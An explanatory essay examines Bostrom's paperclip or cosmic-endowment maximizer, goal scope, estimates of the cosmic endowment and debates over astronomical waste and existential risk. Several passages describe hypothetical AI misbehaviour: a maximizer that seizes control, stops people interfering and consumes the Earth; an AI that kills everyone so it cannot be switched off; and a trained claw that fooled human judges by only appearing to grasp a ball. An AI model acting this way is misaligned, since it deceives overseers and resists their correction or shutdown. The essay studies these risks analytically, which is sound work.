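# Bostrom's cosmic-endowment maximizer: how far the AI catastrophe argument depends on goals without limits

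## What is a cosmic-endowment maximizer?

A cosmic-endowment maximizer is a hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) whose goal is to get as much as possible of one thing, and that can use the resources of the reachable universe to do so. The standard example, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), is an AI whose sole fundamental goal is "to maximize the total number of paperclips in its future lightcone".

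The future light cone of an event is the set of all places and times that something could reach from it without travelling faster than light. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, explains that the expansion of space limits the cone that starts from Earth today to a sphere 16.5 billion light years in radius, which contains fewer than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can now observe. Bostrom's AI cares about the number of paperclips in that entire region, for as long as paperclips can exist there. The "cosmic endowment" is the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading guide to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, it is enough for at least 10^85 computational operations.

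The argument also needs a very powerful AI, because the goal of filling every galaxy with paperclips does no harm in a system that cannot act on it. Bostrom considers a singleton, a single decision-maker with no significant rival, and supposes that it could build von Neumann probes, spacecraft that copy themselves using local material. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) had already sketched how such a machine might come about. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing its goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories.

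### The basic terms

The 2003 paper defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, does not qualify because it is clever in only one domain. The scientific community can do things that no single scientist can, but it does not qualify either, because nobody can have a conversation with it and it is too loosely integrated to count as one intellect. The 2003 definition includes "general wisdom" among the fields, but by 2012 Bostrom uses "intelligence" more narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. The argument about motives uses this narrower sense.

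An AI can "want" something, in the sense needed here, without having urges. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, describe an AI system as having goals if it consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to some favoured set of outcomes.

A final goal is what an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it wants because it helps to achieve a final goal. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page in the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the difference with drivers, who have many destinations but almost all have to stop for fuel. Instrumental goals can also expire. Ngo and colleagues note that a robot that fetches coffee has a reason to stay in working order only until it has fetched the coffee. Bostrom builds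 on the distinction between final and instrumental goals in his instrumental convergence thesis, which says that a wide range of final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same few means.

Expected utility is a way of scoring actions when their results are uncertain. Give every way the world could turn out, w, a number D(w) for how well it satisfies the agent's goals. The expected utility of an act A is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if the agent does A:

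EU(A) = Σ P(w | A) × D(w)

An agent that follows this rule prefers A to B exactly when A has the higher score. A maximizer always picks the available act with the highest score. Suppose one plan yields 100 paperclips for certain, and another has a 1% chance of yielding a million and otherwise yields none. An AI that values every paperclip equally scores the plans at 100 and 10,000, so it chooses the second. An AI that only wants to have at least 100 paperclips scores them at 1 and 0.01, so it chooses the first. Both AIs are maximizers, because the word describes how an agent chooses, and the goal it maximizes can be very modest.

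An agent can also choose a plan without maximizing. *Task goal*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, describes a magic broomstick ordered to fill a cauldron. If the broomstick is a satisficer, it accepts any plan that is good enough, such as one with at least a 95% chance of filling the cauldron at least 90% full.

Misalignment is a mismatch between an AI's goals and the goals people want it to have. Ngo and colleagues treat it as a matter of degree, and they describe an earlier experiment in which researchers used human feedback to train a simulated claw to grab a ball. The system learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, and the human judges rewarded it because the claw appeared to be holding the ball.

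### Any goal at any level of intelligence

Bostrom argues that even a highly capable agent could care about paperclips, because in principle more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, and pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point.

"More or less" allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a very complicated goal. A mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

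Bostrom rejects the obvious objection that a sufficiently intelligent being would come to see what is worth wanting, and would then want it. The objection fails if, as David Hume thought, beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Bostrom draws on this view but does not depend on it. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or it might be extremely intelligent and never acquire those beliefs. Its constitution might even be so alien that nothing in it works like a human belief or desire.

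He also borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pains in the normal way unless they fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit would call that irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because by "intelligence" he means only skill at planning, and the man could still be superb at that. Bostrom treats objective moral truths the same way. A system could plan brilliantly without the faculty needed to grasp such truths, even if every fully rational agent would grasp them and act on them.

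I think the defence works, but only because the thesis is so weak.

The orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and final goals are possible, not how likely a bad goal is in practice. Bostrom notes in a footnote that it does not mean any particular goal would be easy to build into a machine. He suggests that an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would probably be easier to build than one with human-like values. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* goes further, claiming that current methods can produce an enormous variety of final goals, which researchers struggle to predict or shape. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, grants the orthogonality thesis for the sake of argument but mentions a fair doubt about this further claim, which is that an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want any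 of the countless other things it could want.

### Three dimensions of goal scope

The paperclip goal is strange, and it also has no limits. A goal can have either feature without the other. Goal scope is how far a goal reaches, and it has three dimensions:

- space: this room, the Earth, or every galaxy within reach
- time: ten minutes, a century, or for ever
- quantity: a fixed number, or always more

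Writers on AI risk have drawn similar distinctions. Ngo and colleagues use "broadly-scoped goals" for goals that apply to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations. *Task goal* comes closer to the three dimensions, defining a "Task" as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, illustrates the engineering problem with the example of building an AI that will paint every car pink but will not go on to fill its future light cone with pink cars.

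However, the quantity a goal requires is different from the effort an AI puts into achieving it, so an AI might make a great effort to produce a small quantity.

Five example goals show how the dimensions combine.

| Goal | Space | Time | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize paperclips | Everywhere in reach | For ever | Always more |
| Make exactly one million paperclips | Anywhere | No deadline | One million |
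| Make ten million paperclips a year | Anywhere | For ever | Ten million each year, with no final total |
| Deliver a quart of milk within ten minutes | A shop, a home and the route between them | Ten minutes | One quart |
| Keep one planet safe for ever | One planet | For ever | No more than complete safety |

The first goal is unlimited on all three dimensions, and the milk delivery is limited on all three. The other goals are limited on some dimensions but not others, which makes them troublesome because people might loosely call any of them "limited". An order for exactly one million paperclips has a fixed number but no closing date, so the AI could still be working on it, or checking it, a thousand years later. The yearly order is modest in any one year but never ends. The guardian of one planet cares about a tiny region of space, but it does so in every future century, and a threat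 to that region could come from outside.

Small changes in the wording of the goal matter. In Gallow's own version of the milk example, the AI has to deliver the quart as soon as possible. He points out that stopping to hoard resources or develop advanced technology would be irrational, since that would only delay the delivery. The ten-minute version adds a cut-off, after which nothing the AI does can change whether the milk arrived in time.

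Limits on time and quantity can also be gradual. An agent with a discount rate has no fixed deadline, but it gives outcomes less weight the later they come, until they barely count. A goal is open-ended if more resources always add appreciable value, and satiable if modest resources achieve it almost completely, so that more add almost nothing. Even a tiny gain can be a reason to acquire more, and Bostrom argues that an AI with the goal of making just 32 paperclips might go on acquiring resources without end.

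None of this determines whether a goal is a good one. The claw that only seemed to hold the ball had a misaligned goal, but the only damage was a failed exercise. Ngo and colleagues describe another small failure, in which an agent was rewarded for opening boxes that each required one key. Keys were scarce in training. When the researchers made them plentiful, the agent competently kept collecting keys, most of which it could not use.

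A goal without limits can also be benign. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom recommends giving a superintelligence a philanthropic top goal, with a significant share of the benefits going to all humans and probably to many other sentient creatures. If that goal set no limit on the number of lives or on time, the AI might use as much of the cosmic endowment as the paperclip maximizer would, but fill it with good lives. A cosmic-endowment maximizer is therefore dangerous because of both what it maximizes and how much.

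### The AI's goal and the judge's values

How bad an outcome is depends on the values of the person judging it. These values, the evaluative standard, are distinct from the AI's own goal. Bostrom illustrates how judgments depend on values with the example of mechanized looms. The looms made textile production more efficient, but handloom weavers who expected their skills to become obsolete still had good reasons to oppose them.

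Much of the writing on AI catastrophe uses an impersonal standard, which counts the value of lives that might exist in the future alongside the lives of people alive now. By that standard, the number of deaths cannot fully measure a catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) therefore distinguishes human extinction from existential catastrophe, a wider category that also includes the permanent and drastic curtailment of humanity's potential.

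Bostrom does not always judge by that standard. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes a "person-affecting stance", which considers the interests of people who already exist. It compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and finds that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Bostrom's note at the start of the paper says that he had also planned an impersonal analysis but left it out because of length. In an online discussion of the paper, a reply that appears to be his adds that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is the correct one. The two standards may lead to different conclusions about when to build superintelligence.

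An AI's goal can be cosmic in scope when the standard used to judge the outcome is not, and vice versa. Imagine an AI that wants only to finish one calculation on one computer. It kills everyone so that nobody can switch the computer off, finishes, and stops. Its goal was limited, but a judge with an impersonal standard may count the whole cosmic endowment as lost, because nobody from Earth is left to use it. Conversely, if a paperclip maximizer kills everyone and spreads across a billion galaxies, a judge who cares only about people alive today counts their deaths but not the loss of the galaxies.

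So a loss of cosmic size does not prove that the AI had cosmic aims. The paperclip story includes both, which makes it easy to miss that the story has several steps. Developers build a powerful AI with a final goal they did not intend. That goal gives the AI reasons to gather resources and to stop people from interfering. The AI takes control, then expands into space and uses up what humanity might have used. Which of these steps require the AI's goal to be unlimited?

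## How large is the cosmic endowment?

Bostrom has twice estimated the size of the endowment by counting the human lives its resources could support. In 2003, he estimated how many possible lives are lost for every second that people delay settling the nearby galaxies. In 2014, he estimated that everything within reach could support a total of at least 10^58 lives. That total depends heavily on one assumption about what kind of lives these would be.

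### The 2003 estimate

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, considers only the Virgo Supercluster, the large collection of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. He takes it to contain about 10^13 stars. With advanced nanotechnology, each star could power a planet-sized computer that performs 10^42 operations per second. A human brain performs roughly 10^17 operations per second or fewer, and Bostrom thinks that simulating convincing surroundings for it would not take much more. The number of simulated people who could be alive at any one time is therefore:

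10^13 × 10^42 ÷ 10^17 = 10^38

If each of them lives for a century, the supercluster could support 10^38 lives per century. A century has about three billion seconds, so every second of delay costs about 10^29 lives. (The quotient is closer to 3 × 10^28, but a factor of three makes no difference here.)

Bostrom repeats the calculation with biological humans for readers who doubt that a person could exist on a computer. Ten billion people around each star gives a total of 10^23 people and a loss of more than 10^13 lives per second. He also mentions a far larger estimate by the astronomer Milan Ćirković, at least 10^46 lives per century. He sets it aside because it assumes that a civilization could make productive use of all the energy now going to waste, which no known technology comes close to doing.

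### The 2014 estimate

The later calculation appears in a box in chapter 6 of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and *How big is the cosmic endowment*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reprints it. This time Bostrom includes every star that von Neumann probes from Earth could reach. Probes travelling at 50% of the speed of light could reach about 6 × 10^18 stars, and those travelling at 99% about 2 × 10^20.

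Bostrom starts with people living on planets. He assumes that one star in ten has a planet that is habitable or could be made so, and that each of these planets holds a billion people for a billion years. If each life lasts a century, one planet supports 10^16 lives, and all the planets together support about 10^35. Taking apart uninhabitable planets to build habitable ones would multiply this by a hundred or more. O'Neill cylinders, rotating space settlements whose inhabitants live on the inner surface, would bring the total to perhaps 10^43 lives.

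Simulated people raise it much further. Bostrom imagines a Dyson sphere around each star, a system of solar collectors that captures most of the star's output. Physics sets a minimum energy cost for erasing one bit of information, known as the Landauer limit, and at room temperature it is about 3 × 10^-21 joules. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, enough to pay for roughly 10^47 erasures per second, and 10^47 operations per second is Bostrom's figure for the computing power of one star. The rest is multiplication and division:

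- All the reachable stars together: 10^20 × 10^47 = 10^67 operations per second
- Over the 10^18 seconds for which a typical star shines: 10^67 × 10^18 = 10^85 operations
- One simulated life, at 10^18 operations per second for a century: about 10^27 operations
- Number of lives: 10^85 ÷ 10^27 = 10^58

The 2014 figures imply 10^49 simulated people alive at once, a hundred billion times the 2003 figure of 10^38. The wider region adds a factor of 10^7 and the better computers another 10^5, while a higher estimate of the computing power a brain needs reduces the total by a factor of ten. Arbital's *Cosmic endowment*, an entry in an online reference work, combines 4 × 10^20 reachable stars with the older figure of 10^42 operations per star. Assuming 10^16 operations per second for a human-equivalent existence, that would make about 4 × 10^46 people at once, though the entry calls its brain estimate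 "handwavy".

By Bostrom's figures, a single star with a Dyson sphere could power 10^65 operations before it burned out, enough for 10^38 simulated lives. That is a thousand times as many lives as all the habitable planets in the reachable universe could support. If simulated people are possible and count as people, a civilization that never left the solar system could be larger than one that settled all those planets.

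One reader of the LessWrong post objects to counting lives, because Bostrom's numbers assume separate, human-like individuals, whereas a digital society might resemble a swarm in which the individual is not what matters. A paperclip maximizer would measure the endowment by mass rather than lives. If 2 × 10^20 stars each have half the Sun's mass, they would make about 2 × 10^53 one-gram paperclips, though this ignores the fact that stars are mostly hydrogen.

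### Why most galaxies are out of reach

Gravity holds galaxies together, both individually and in groups, but the space between the groups is stretching. Ord describes this stretching with a scale factor, a(t), the size of space at time t relative to its size today. In the standard cosmological model, the distances between groups will eventually double every 12 billion years.

Imagine plotting the trip of a light ray on a map of where the galaxies are today. The ray always moves at the speed of light, but as space stretches, each light year that it travels covers a smaller part of the map. The total distance it can cover on the map is:

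r = ∫ c dt / a(t), from now to the infinite future

This total is finite. If lengths were already doubling every 12 billion years, the ray would cover 8.7 billion light years of the map in the first 12 billion years, 4.3 billion in the next, and half the previous distance in each later period, so it would never pass 17.3 billion. The full calculation gives the 16.5 billion light years mentioned earlier, because space is currently expanding a little faster than that doubling rate.

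Galaxies more than about 14.4 billion light years away are receding faster than light, but a signal sent today could still reach the nearest of them, because the expansion carries the signal along too. Ord points out that even some textbooks wrongly treat any galaxy receding faster than light as out of reach.

The reachable region contains about 20 billion galaxies, and roughly three of them become unreachable every year. That loss is enormous in absolute terms, but it is only about one part in five billion of the region's volume. Waiting a million years would put about 0.02% of the galaxies out of reach, and waiting a billion years about 20%. After about 150 billion years, only the Local Group, the 55 galaxies that gravity keeps near us, would remain reachable. So a delay that loses 10^29 lives a second on Bostrom's 2003 figures can still leave almost the whole endowment intact.

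The limit is stricter for anything that has to come back. A ship or signal that travels more than half of the 16.5 billion light years can never return, even at the speed of light. So an agent that wanted to bring distant resources home, or to hear from its probes, could use at most an eighth of the reachable volume.

These limits depend on the expansion continuing to accelerate. Ord says the standard model has strong experimental support but that some evidence casts doubt on it. If a model without acceleration replaced it, the limits might not hold.

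### How far probes could travel

Spacecraft are slower than light, and they have to stop when they arrive. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) work out whether a civilization not much more advanced than ours could send probes to every galaxy it could reach. In their plan, automated factories take apart Mercury in about 31 years and turn it into a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun. The collectors power launchers that fire probes directly at the target galaxies. Each probe carries a self-copying payload of about 30 grams.

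Stopping a probe is the hard part, because it has to carry the fuel it needs to slow down. A fission rocket would have to weigh more than Jupiter to stop a 30-gram payload travelling at 99% of the speed of light. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore choose a suitable rocket for each speed.

| Launch speed | Rocket for stopping | Distance reached (billion light years) | Galaxies reached |
|---|---|---|---|
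| 50% of light speed | Fission | 4.0 | 116 million |
| 80% of light speed | Fusion | 7.6 | 762 million |
| 99% of light speed | Antimatter | 13.3 | 4.13 billion |

Even the most energy-intensive of these launches needs only about six hours of the Sun's output. If the payload weighed 500 tonnes, more than ten million times as much, the launches would take up to 11,400 years of the Sun's output, which is still very little on a cosmic timescale. The plan relies on technologies that do not exist, but most of them have substitutes.

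Speed matters more, since roughly doubling it in the table increases the number of galaxies about 36 times. The increase is smaller under Ord's method, where range is proportional to speed and volume grows with the cube of range, so doubling the speed gives eight times the volume. The results differ because Armstrong and Sandberg's probes coast all the way, and the expansion of space gradually slows them relative to the galaxies they pass. Ord's ships maintain their speed, for instance by accelerating again after each stage of the journey. Bostrom's star counts at 50% and 99% of the speed of light differ by a factor of 33, which suggests that his probes coast too.

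Estimates of the number of reachable stars are closer than one might expect. Ord estimates that the whole region light could reach contains between 10^21 and 10^23 stars, 5 to 500 times Bostrom's figure for fast probes. Uncertainty that large would be a serious problem in most subjects, but it matters little here.

### Other civilizations

Bostrom assumes in both estimates that no other civilization settles the region first. In a footnote to the 2003 paper, he acknowledges that the larger the region, the less certain we can be that another civilization will not have settled significant parts of it. His 2014 figure of 10^58 lives is explicitly conditional on there being no other civilizations in the universe. The obvious objection is that in a universe this old and large, the whole endowment is very unlikely to be left for us. Armstrong and Sandberg cite an estimate that, of the Milky Way's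 stars that could have planets with complex life, 75% are older than the Sun.

However, if we could reach other galaxies this easily, their inhabitants could have reached ours. Armstrong and Sandberg reverse their calculation and find that probes travelling at half the speed of light could have arrived here from more than 2.5 million galaxies if they had set out two billion years ago. If they had set out five billion years ago at 99% of the speed of light, they could have come from 388 million. We see no sign that any did. The easier expansion is, the more strongly this absence suggests that expanding civilizations are rare, at least in our part of the universe. It is much weaker evidence about distant regions, since a civilization that spreads at almost the speed of light arrives soon after the first light that could reveal it.

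Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that an empty sky should not surprise us. Estimates of the number of civilizations multiply several factors, such as the chance that life begins on a suitable planet, and some of these factors are uncertain by many powers of ten. Multiplying best guesses hides that uncertainty. Suppose, using invented numbers, that conditions in a region are equally likely to produce an average of 1,000 civilizations or an average of 0.0001. The overall average is about 500, yet there is about a 50% chance that the region is empty.

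Another argument starts from how early we seem to be. *Optimistic resolution of the Fermi paradox*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports an argument that the universe has at least as much habitable time ahead of it as behind it, and that advanced life will appear far more often later on. That would place us among the first 1% of civilizations like ours. The post treats this as good news because an early civilization has few rivals. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by Robin Hanson and colleagues, proposes a less comforting explanation, in which "loud" civilizations (also called "grabby") expand until they fill the available space and leave no room for latecomers. Any civilization that arises must then arise early, so our earliness is not evidence that we are alone.

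The optimistic reading leaves Bostrom's total roughly unchanged. On Hanson's view, the borders of other civilizations would stop us long before cosmic expansion did. When a reader raises this problem in the comments on *How big is the cosmic endowment*, another replies, "Sure, divide by 1000 or something". That figure is a guess, but even such a drastic cut would only reduce 10^58 to 10^55. Uncertainty about whether the universe is empty also has a modest effect on the expected total. Someone who accepts Bostrom's other figures but gives his empty universe only a 1% chance should still expect at least 10^56 simulated lives on average.

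Competition changes the value of speed. Olson (2016), in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization*, considers a young civilization that can already see another one expanding when it sets out. Faster ships help the newcomer only up to a point. Beyond that, a higher speed limit leaves the newcomer worse off, because the older civilization had a head start. Olson finds that even an extreme distance between the two helps the newcomer surprisingly little.

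### The assumptions that matter most

Bostrom calls his 10^85 operations a lower bound, partly because a civilization could perform more by waiting. The Landauer limit falls with temperature, so the same energy allows more computation in a colder universe. Few other choices affect the total as much as waiting, which could increase it by a factor of 10^30, according to another comment on the LessWrong post. The comment also mentions an upper bound of 1.35 × 10^120 operations, which the physicists Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman derived from the acceleration of the universe.

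| Assumption | Alternatives | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|
| When the computing happens | While the stars shine, or after the universe cools | Up to 10^30 times |
| Kind of life | People on planets, or simulated people | 10^23 times |
| Range | The Milky Way only, or every reachable galaxy | About 10^9 times |
| Computing power per star | 10^42 or 10^47 operations per second | 10^5 times |
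| Other civilizations | A thousandth of the region, or all of it | 10^3 times |
| Speed of probes | 50% or 99% of light speed | About 33 times |
| Computing power per brain | 10^17 or 10^18 operations per second | 10 times |
| Departure | Now, or in a million years | About 0.02% |

The first two rows concern computation and simulated minds, and they affect the estimate more than any finding about galaxies could. A sceptic also has most reason to reject these assumptions, because nobody has simulated a human mind or shown that a simulation would have experiences. The astronomy is better established, but it leaves open whether any craft can cross intergalactic space and still work when it arrives.

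A sceptic could reject all of the speculative technology except travel between stars, and assume that people will live only on natural planets in the Milky Way. Armstrong and Sandberg put the number of stars in the galaxy at about 250 billion. Under Bostrom's assumptions about planets, the galaxy would still have room for about 2.5 × 10^26 lives, or tens of quadrillions for each person alive today.

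## Why did losing the endowment become the measure of catastrophe?

Bostrom estimates how many people the cosmic endowment could support. Someone could accept every figure and still see nothing wrong with leaving the endowment unused, because the figures don't establish that it would be bad if those people never existed. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argues that it would be bad, and that this gives us an overwhelming reason to avoid permanent failure.

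### Safety before speed

The argument has five steps:

- An advanced civilization could use the resources within reach to support a vast number of people.
- Their lives would be worth living, so it is a loss if they never exist.
- Stars burn whether or not anyone uses them, so every year of delay costs some of those lives.
- Delay costs a few years out of billions, whereas failing to settle space at all costs everything.
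- Reducing the risk of failure therefore matters more than speed.

Taken alone, the point about delay favours settling space quickly, and Bostrom remarks that few other good causes could match the value of doing so even one second sooner. However, a civilization that destroys itself never settles space, and he claims that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

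Bostrom does not show his working, but it is easy to reconstruct. Suppose that a successful civilization produces value at a steady rate for T years, and that its chance of succeeding is p. A delay of d years then costs a fraction d/T of the total value, but only if the civilization succeeds, so the expected cost is p × d/T. An extra percentage point of success is worth 0.01 of the total. The two are equal when:

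d = 0.01 × T / p

Galaxies last for billions of years. If T is one billion years and success is almost certain, d is 10 million years. A longer future or a lower chance of success makes d longer. Over 10 million years, the expansion of space puts only a negligible share of galaxies out of reach.

The delays that people can cause last only years or decades. Bostrom concludes that for utilitarians, who judge actions by the total well-being they produce, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". Speed can still matter if it reduces that risk. Bostrom's 2026 paper cites a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which faster economic growth shortens a dangerous period, because richer societies spend more on protecting themselves.

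This measure of loss doesn't depend on an AI's goals. An asteroid that killed everyone next year would cause as great a loss as a paperclip maximizer that did so. Bostrom coined "astronomical waste" for the loss caused by delay, but later writers usually use it for the loss caused by failure. The researcher Carl Shulman, for example, uses the phrase for what an asteroid would destroy by making humanity extinct.

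### What the judge has to value

Bostrom extends the argument beyond utilitarians. A good life might consist of friendship, noble character and beauty rather than pleasure, and the loss would be just as large. He needs a standard that adds up value across people, counts later lives as much as earlier ones, and includes people who might never exist. He also needs the future lives to be good, which he calls a weak assumption because most people think life is worth living even now, and a civilization able to settle galaxies could probably provide at least tolerable conditions. However, such a civilization might not provide those conditions even if it could.

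Value might not grow in proportion to the number of lives. If variety matters, the trillionth similar life may add less than the first. In an extreme case, where value grows only with the logarithm of the population, 10^58 lives are worth less than six times as much as 10^10. Bostrom replies that it is enough if some significant part of what matters does grow in proportion. That works if we put all our values on a single scale and sum them, because the part that keeps growing eventually outweighs the rest. But a person could instead limit how much influence any one value has, which would keep that part from dominating.

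Bostrom also says his conclusion can hold with "some degree" of discounting, but at a constant annual rate that degree is very small. With a discount rate of 1% a year, one percentage point of risk is worth a delay of only about one year, and the value of a galaxy settled a million years from now is divided by more than 10^4,000. No estimate of the endowment is large enough to make up for that. The usual reply is that happiness and suffering matter just as much when they happen later. I find this convincing, though Bostrom concedes in a footnote that utilitarians may have to compromise on it if their actions could affect infinitely many people.

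The most disputed condition is that possible people count. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, introduces the debate with Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% of humanity and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second would be many times worse, although it kills only slightly more people, because it also prevents all the lives that would have followed.

There are other reasons to think extinction especially bad. It would end every culture, along with all art and science, and leave humanity's projects unfinished. These losses do not obviously grow with the number of galaxies humanity could settle, so they could make extinction uniquely bad without making the loss astronomically large.

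### What counts as an existential catastrophe

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) had already defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Under this definition, permanence matters more than the number of deaths. A world war fought with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would be horrible, but neither would qualify because humanity could eventually recover.

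In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom redefined an existential catastrophe as premature extinction or the lasting destruction of humanity's "potential for desirable future development". The word "desirable" is useful when the threat is an AI. A paperclip maximizer would itself be intelligent and come from Earth, and it might develop technology and settle galaxies for billions of years, so under the earlier definition one could quibble about whether any potential had been lost.

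The 2013 paper also restates the argument without assuming space settlement or simulated minds. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, sets out the calculation. If Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, and each life lasts a century, there will be 10^16 lives. Reducing existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point, or 10^-8, then saves 10^8 lives on average. The endowment makes the stakes larger, but the case for treating extinction as a loss of future lives does not depend on it.

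The definition still leaves some awkward cases. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves (2023) asks whether the loss should be one of potential or of expected value. If a disaster left a few thousand survivors with a 1% chance of rebuilding civilization, the best possible future would still be open to them, so in one sense their potential would be intact, but the expected value of the future would have fallen by about 99%. Greaves also asks whether to judge an event by the prospects it leaves or by how things actually turn out. If the survivors did rebuild, the disaster would count as an existential catastrophe only if we judged it by the prospects it left.

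### Does the future last long enough?

Thorstad grants most of the moral premises for the sake of argument but disputes the arithmetic. He challenges the assumption that once we survive the present danger, we can expect a long future to follow.

*High risk, low reward* starts with a simple model developed by Toby Ord. Every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is:

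V = v × (1 − r) / r

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth four centuries. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

If people reduce the risk in this century alone by a fraction f, the chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving is worth v / r, counting this century and everything that may follow. The gain is the product of the two, which is f × v because r cancels out. Even eliminating the risk for a century (f = 1) would be worth only one extra century, however dangerous the world is.

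When the risk is 20% per century, reducing it by one percentage point is worth 0.05 centuries, or five years, of civilization at its present scale, compared with Bostrom's figure of 10 million years.

One objection is that future centuries may be far more valuable than this one. Thorstad considers linear growth, in which the hundredth century is worth 100 times as much as the first, and quadratic growth, in which it is worth 10,000 times as much. The table gives the value of reducing this century's risk by a tenth, in multiples of the present century's value.

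| Risk per century | No growth | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 2% | 0.1 | 5 | 495 |
| 0.2% | 0.1 | 50 | 49,950 |
| 0.02% | 0.1 | 500 | About 5 million |

Growth greatly increases the expected value of the future, but only if existential risk is low. This is awkward for people who argue that existential risk should be our top priority because it is so high. The higher the risk they expect in every future century, the less future value they can expect to save by preventing a catastrophe now.

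Supposing that our actions reduce the risk in every future century doesn't help much either. Thorstad calculates that, in the model without growth, permanently cutting the risk per century from 20% to 18% would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

The same problem affects the 2013 calculation. For humanity to have even a 10^-8 chance of surviving for ten million centuries, the average risk per century must be below about two in a million. That is around 100,000 times lower than the 15–20% that many writers on existential risk estimate for this century. Raising the chance of a billion-year future even slightly may therefore require an enormous reduction in risk.

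Thorstad shows how much this matters using an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie. They consider spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of biological catastrophe by 1%, and assume that Earth would otherwise support ten billion people for a million years. Their most favourable model gives a cost of between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. If the total existential risk is 20% per century and the money reduces biological risk only in this century, the cost rises to between $250 and $1,000, compared with about $100 per year of life saved for the best global health programmes. If the total risk is 1% per century, the cost is $13 to $50, which makes the biological programme cheaper again.

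Settling space does not automatically solve the problem. Thorstad examines a model by Christian Tarsney that compares spending a million dollars to reduce the risk of extinction over the next thousand years with spending it to provide 10,000 years of healthy life for certain. If humanity later spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, reducing extinction risk is the better choice as long as the long-run risk is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad thinks settlers would spend perhaps a thousand years filling each world before moving on, which would slow the expansion to 0.5% of the speed of light and lower the threshold to about 0.15% per century.

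Thorstad also doubts that future populations will be as large as resources allow. One projection, by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears, assumes that women will eventually have 1.66 children on average, which implies that only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. That is a serious problem for the supposedly conservative scenario of a billion people on Earth for a billion years. The projection has much less bearing on simulated people, who make up almost all of Bostrom's larger totals and whom Thorstad leaves out.

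The best reply to Thorstad is that the risk may fall over time. Many people who worry about existential risk believe that we live in a "time of perils", when technology has made us dangerous to ourselves but we have not yet learned to manage it. They expect the risk to fall to a low level and stay there if humanity survives. If value did not grow, the risk would have to fall to about one in ten million per century to recover Bostrom's 10 million years.

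Thorstad thinks the evidence for such a fall is weak. One reason to expect it is that a civilization spread over many galaxies would be hard to destroy. Cosmic expansion would eventually leave its settlements unable to reach one another, so no single disaster could kill them all. However, they might share a flaw they had carried from the start.

A fall in risk would also be hard to rule out. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to put the chance of humanity surviving for a billion years either very high or very low. Uncertainty about the risk also favours the optimists. If the annual risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 0.01%, the expected length of the future is the average of 1,000 and 10,000 years, or 5,500 years, most of which comes from the safer possibility.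 By the same reasoning, a 1% chance of a safe billion years adds 10 million years to the expected future.

Thorstad has shown that a large future is an extra assumption, though not that the future is small. Someone who thinks humanity will always face a 20% risk per century should not use Bostrom's exchange rate.

### Tiny probabilities

When the stakes are large enough, even a tiny chance of success can seem to justify anything. A 10^-40 chance of securing 10^58 lives has an expected value of 10^18 lives, more than a hundred million times the number of people alive today. A strict maximizer of expected value would sacrifice everyone now living for that chance. Philosophers call this willingness fanaticism, and many regard it as a reason to reject simple expected-value reasoning.

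Ignoring every probability below some threshold also causes trouble. If a billion people each do something with an independent one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, each of them could ignore the risk, yet a catastrophe is more likely than not.

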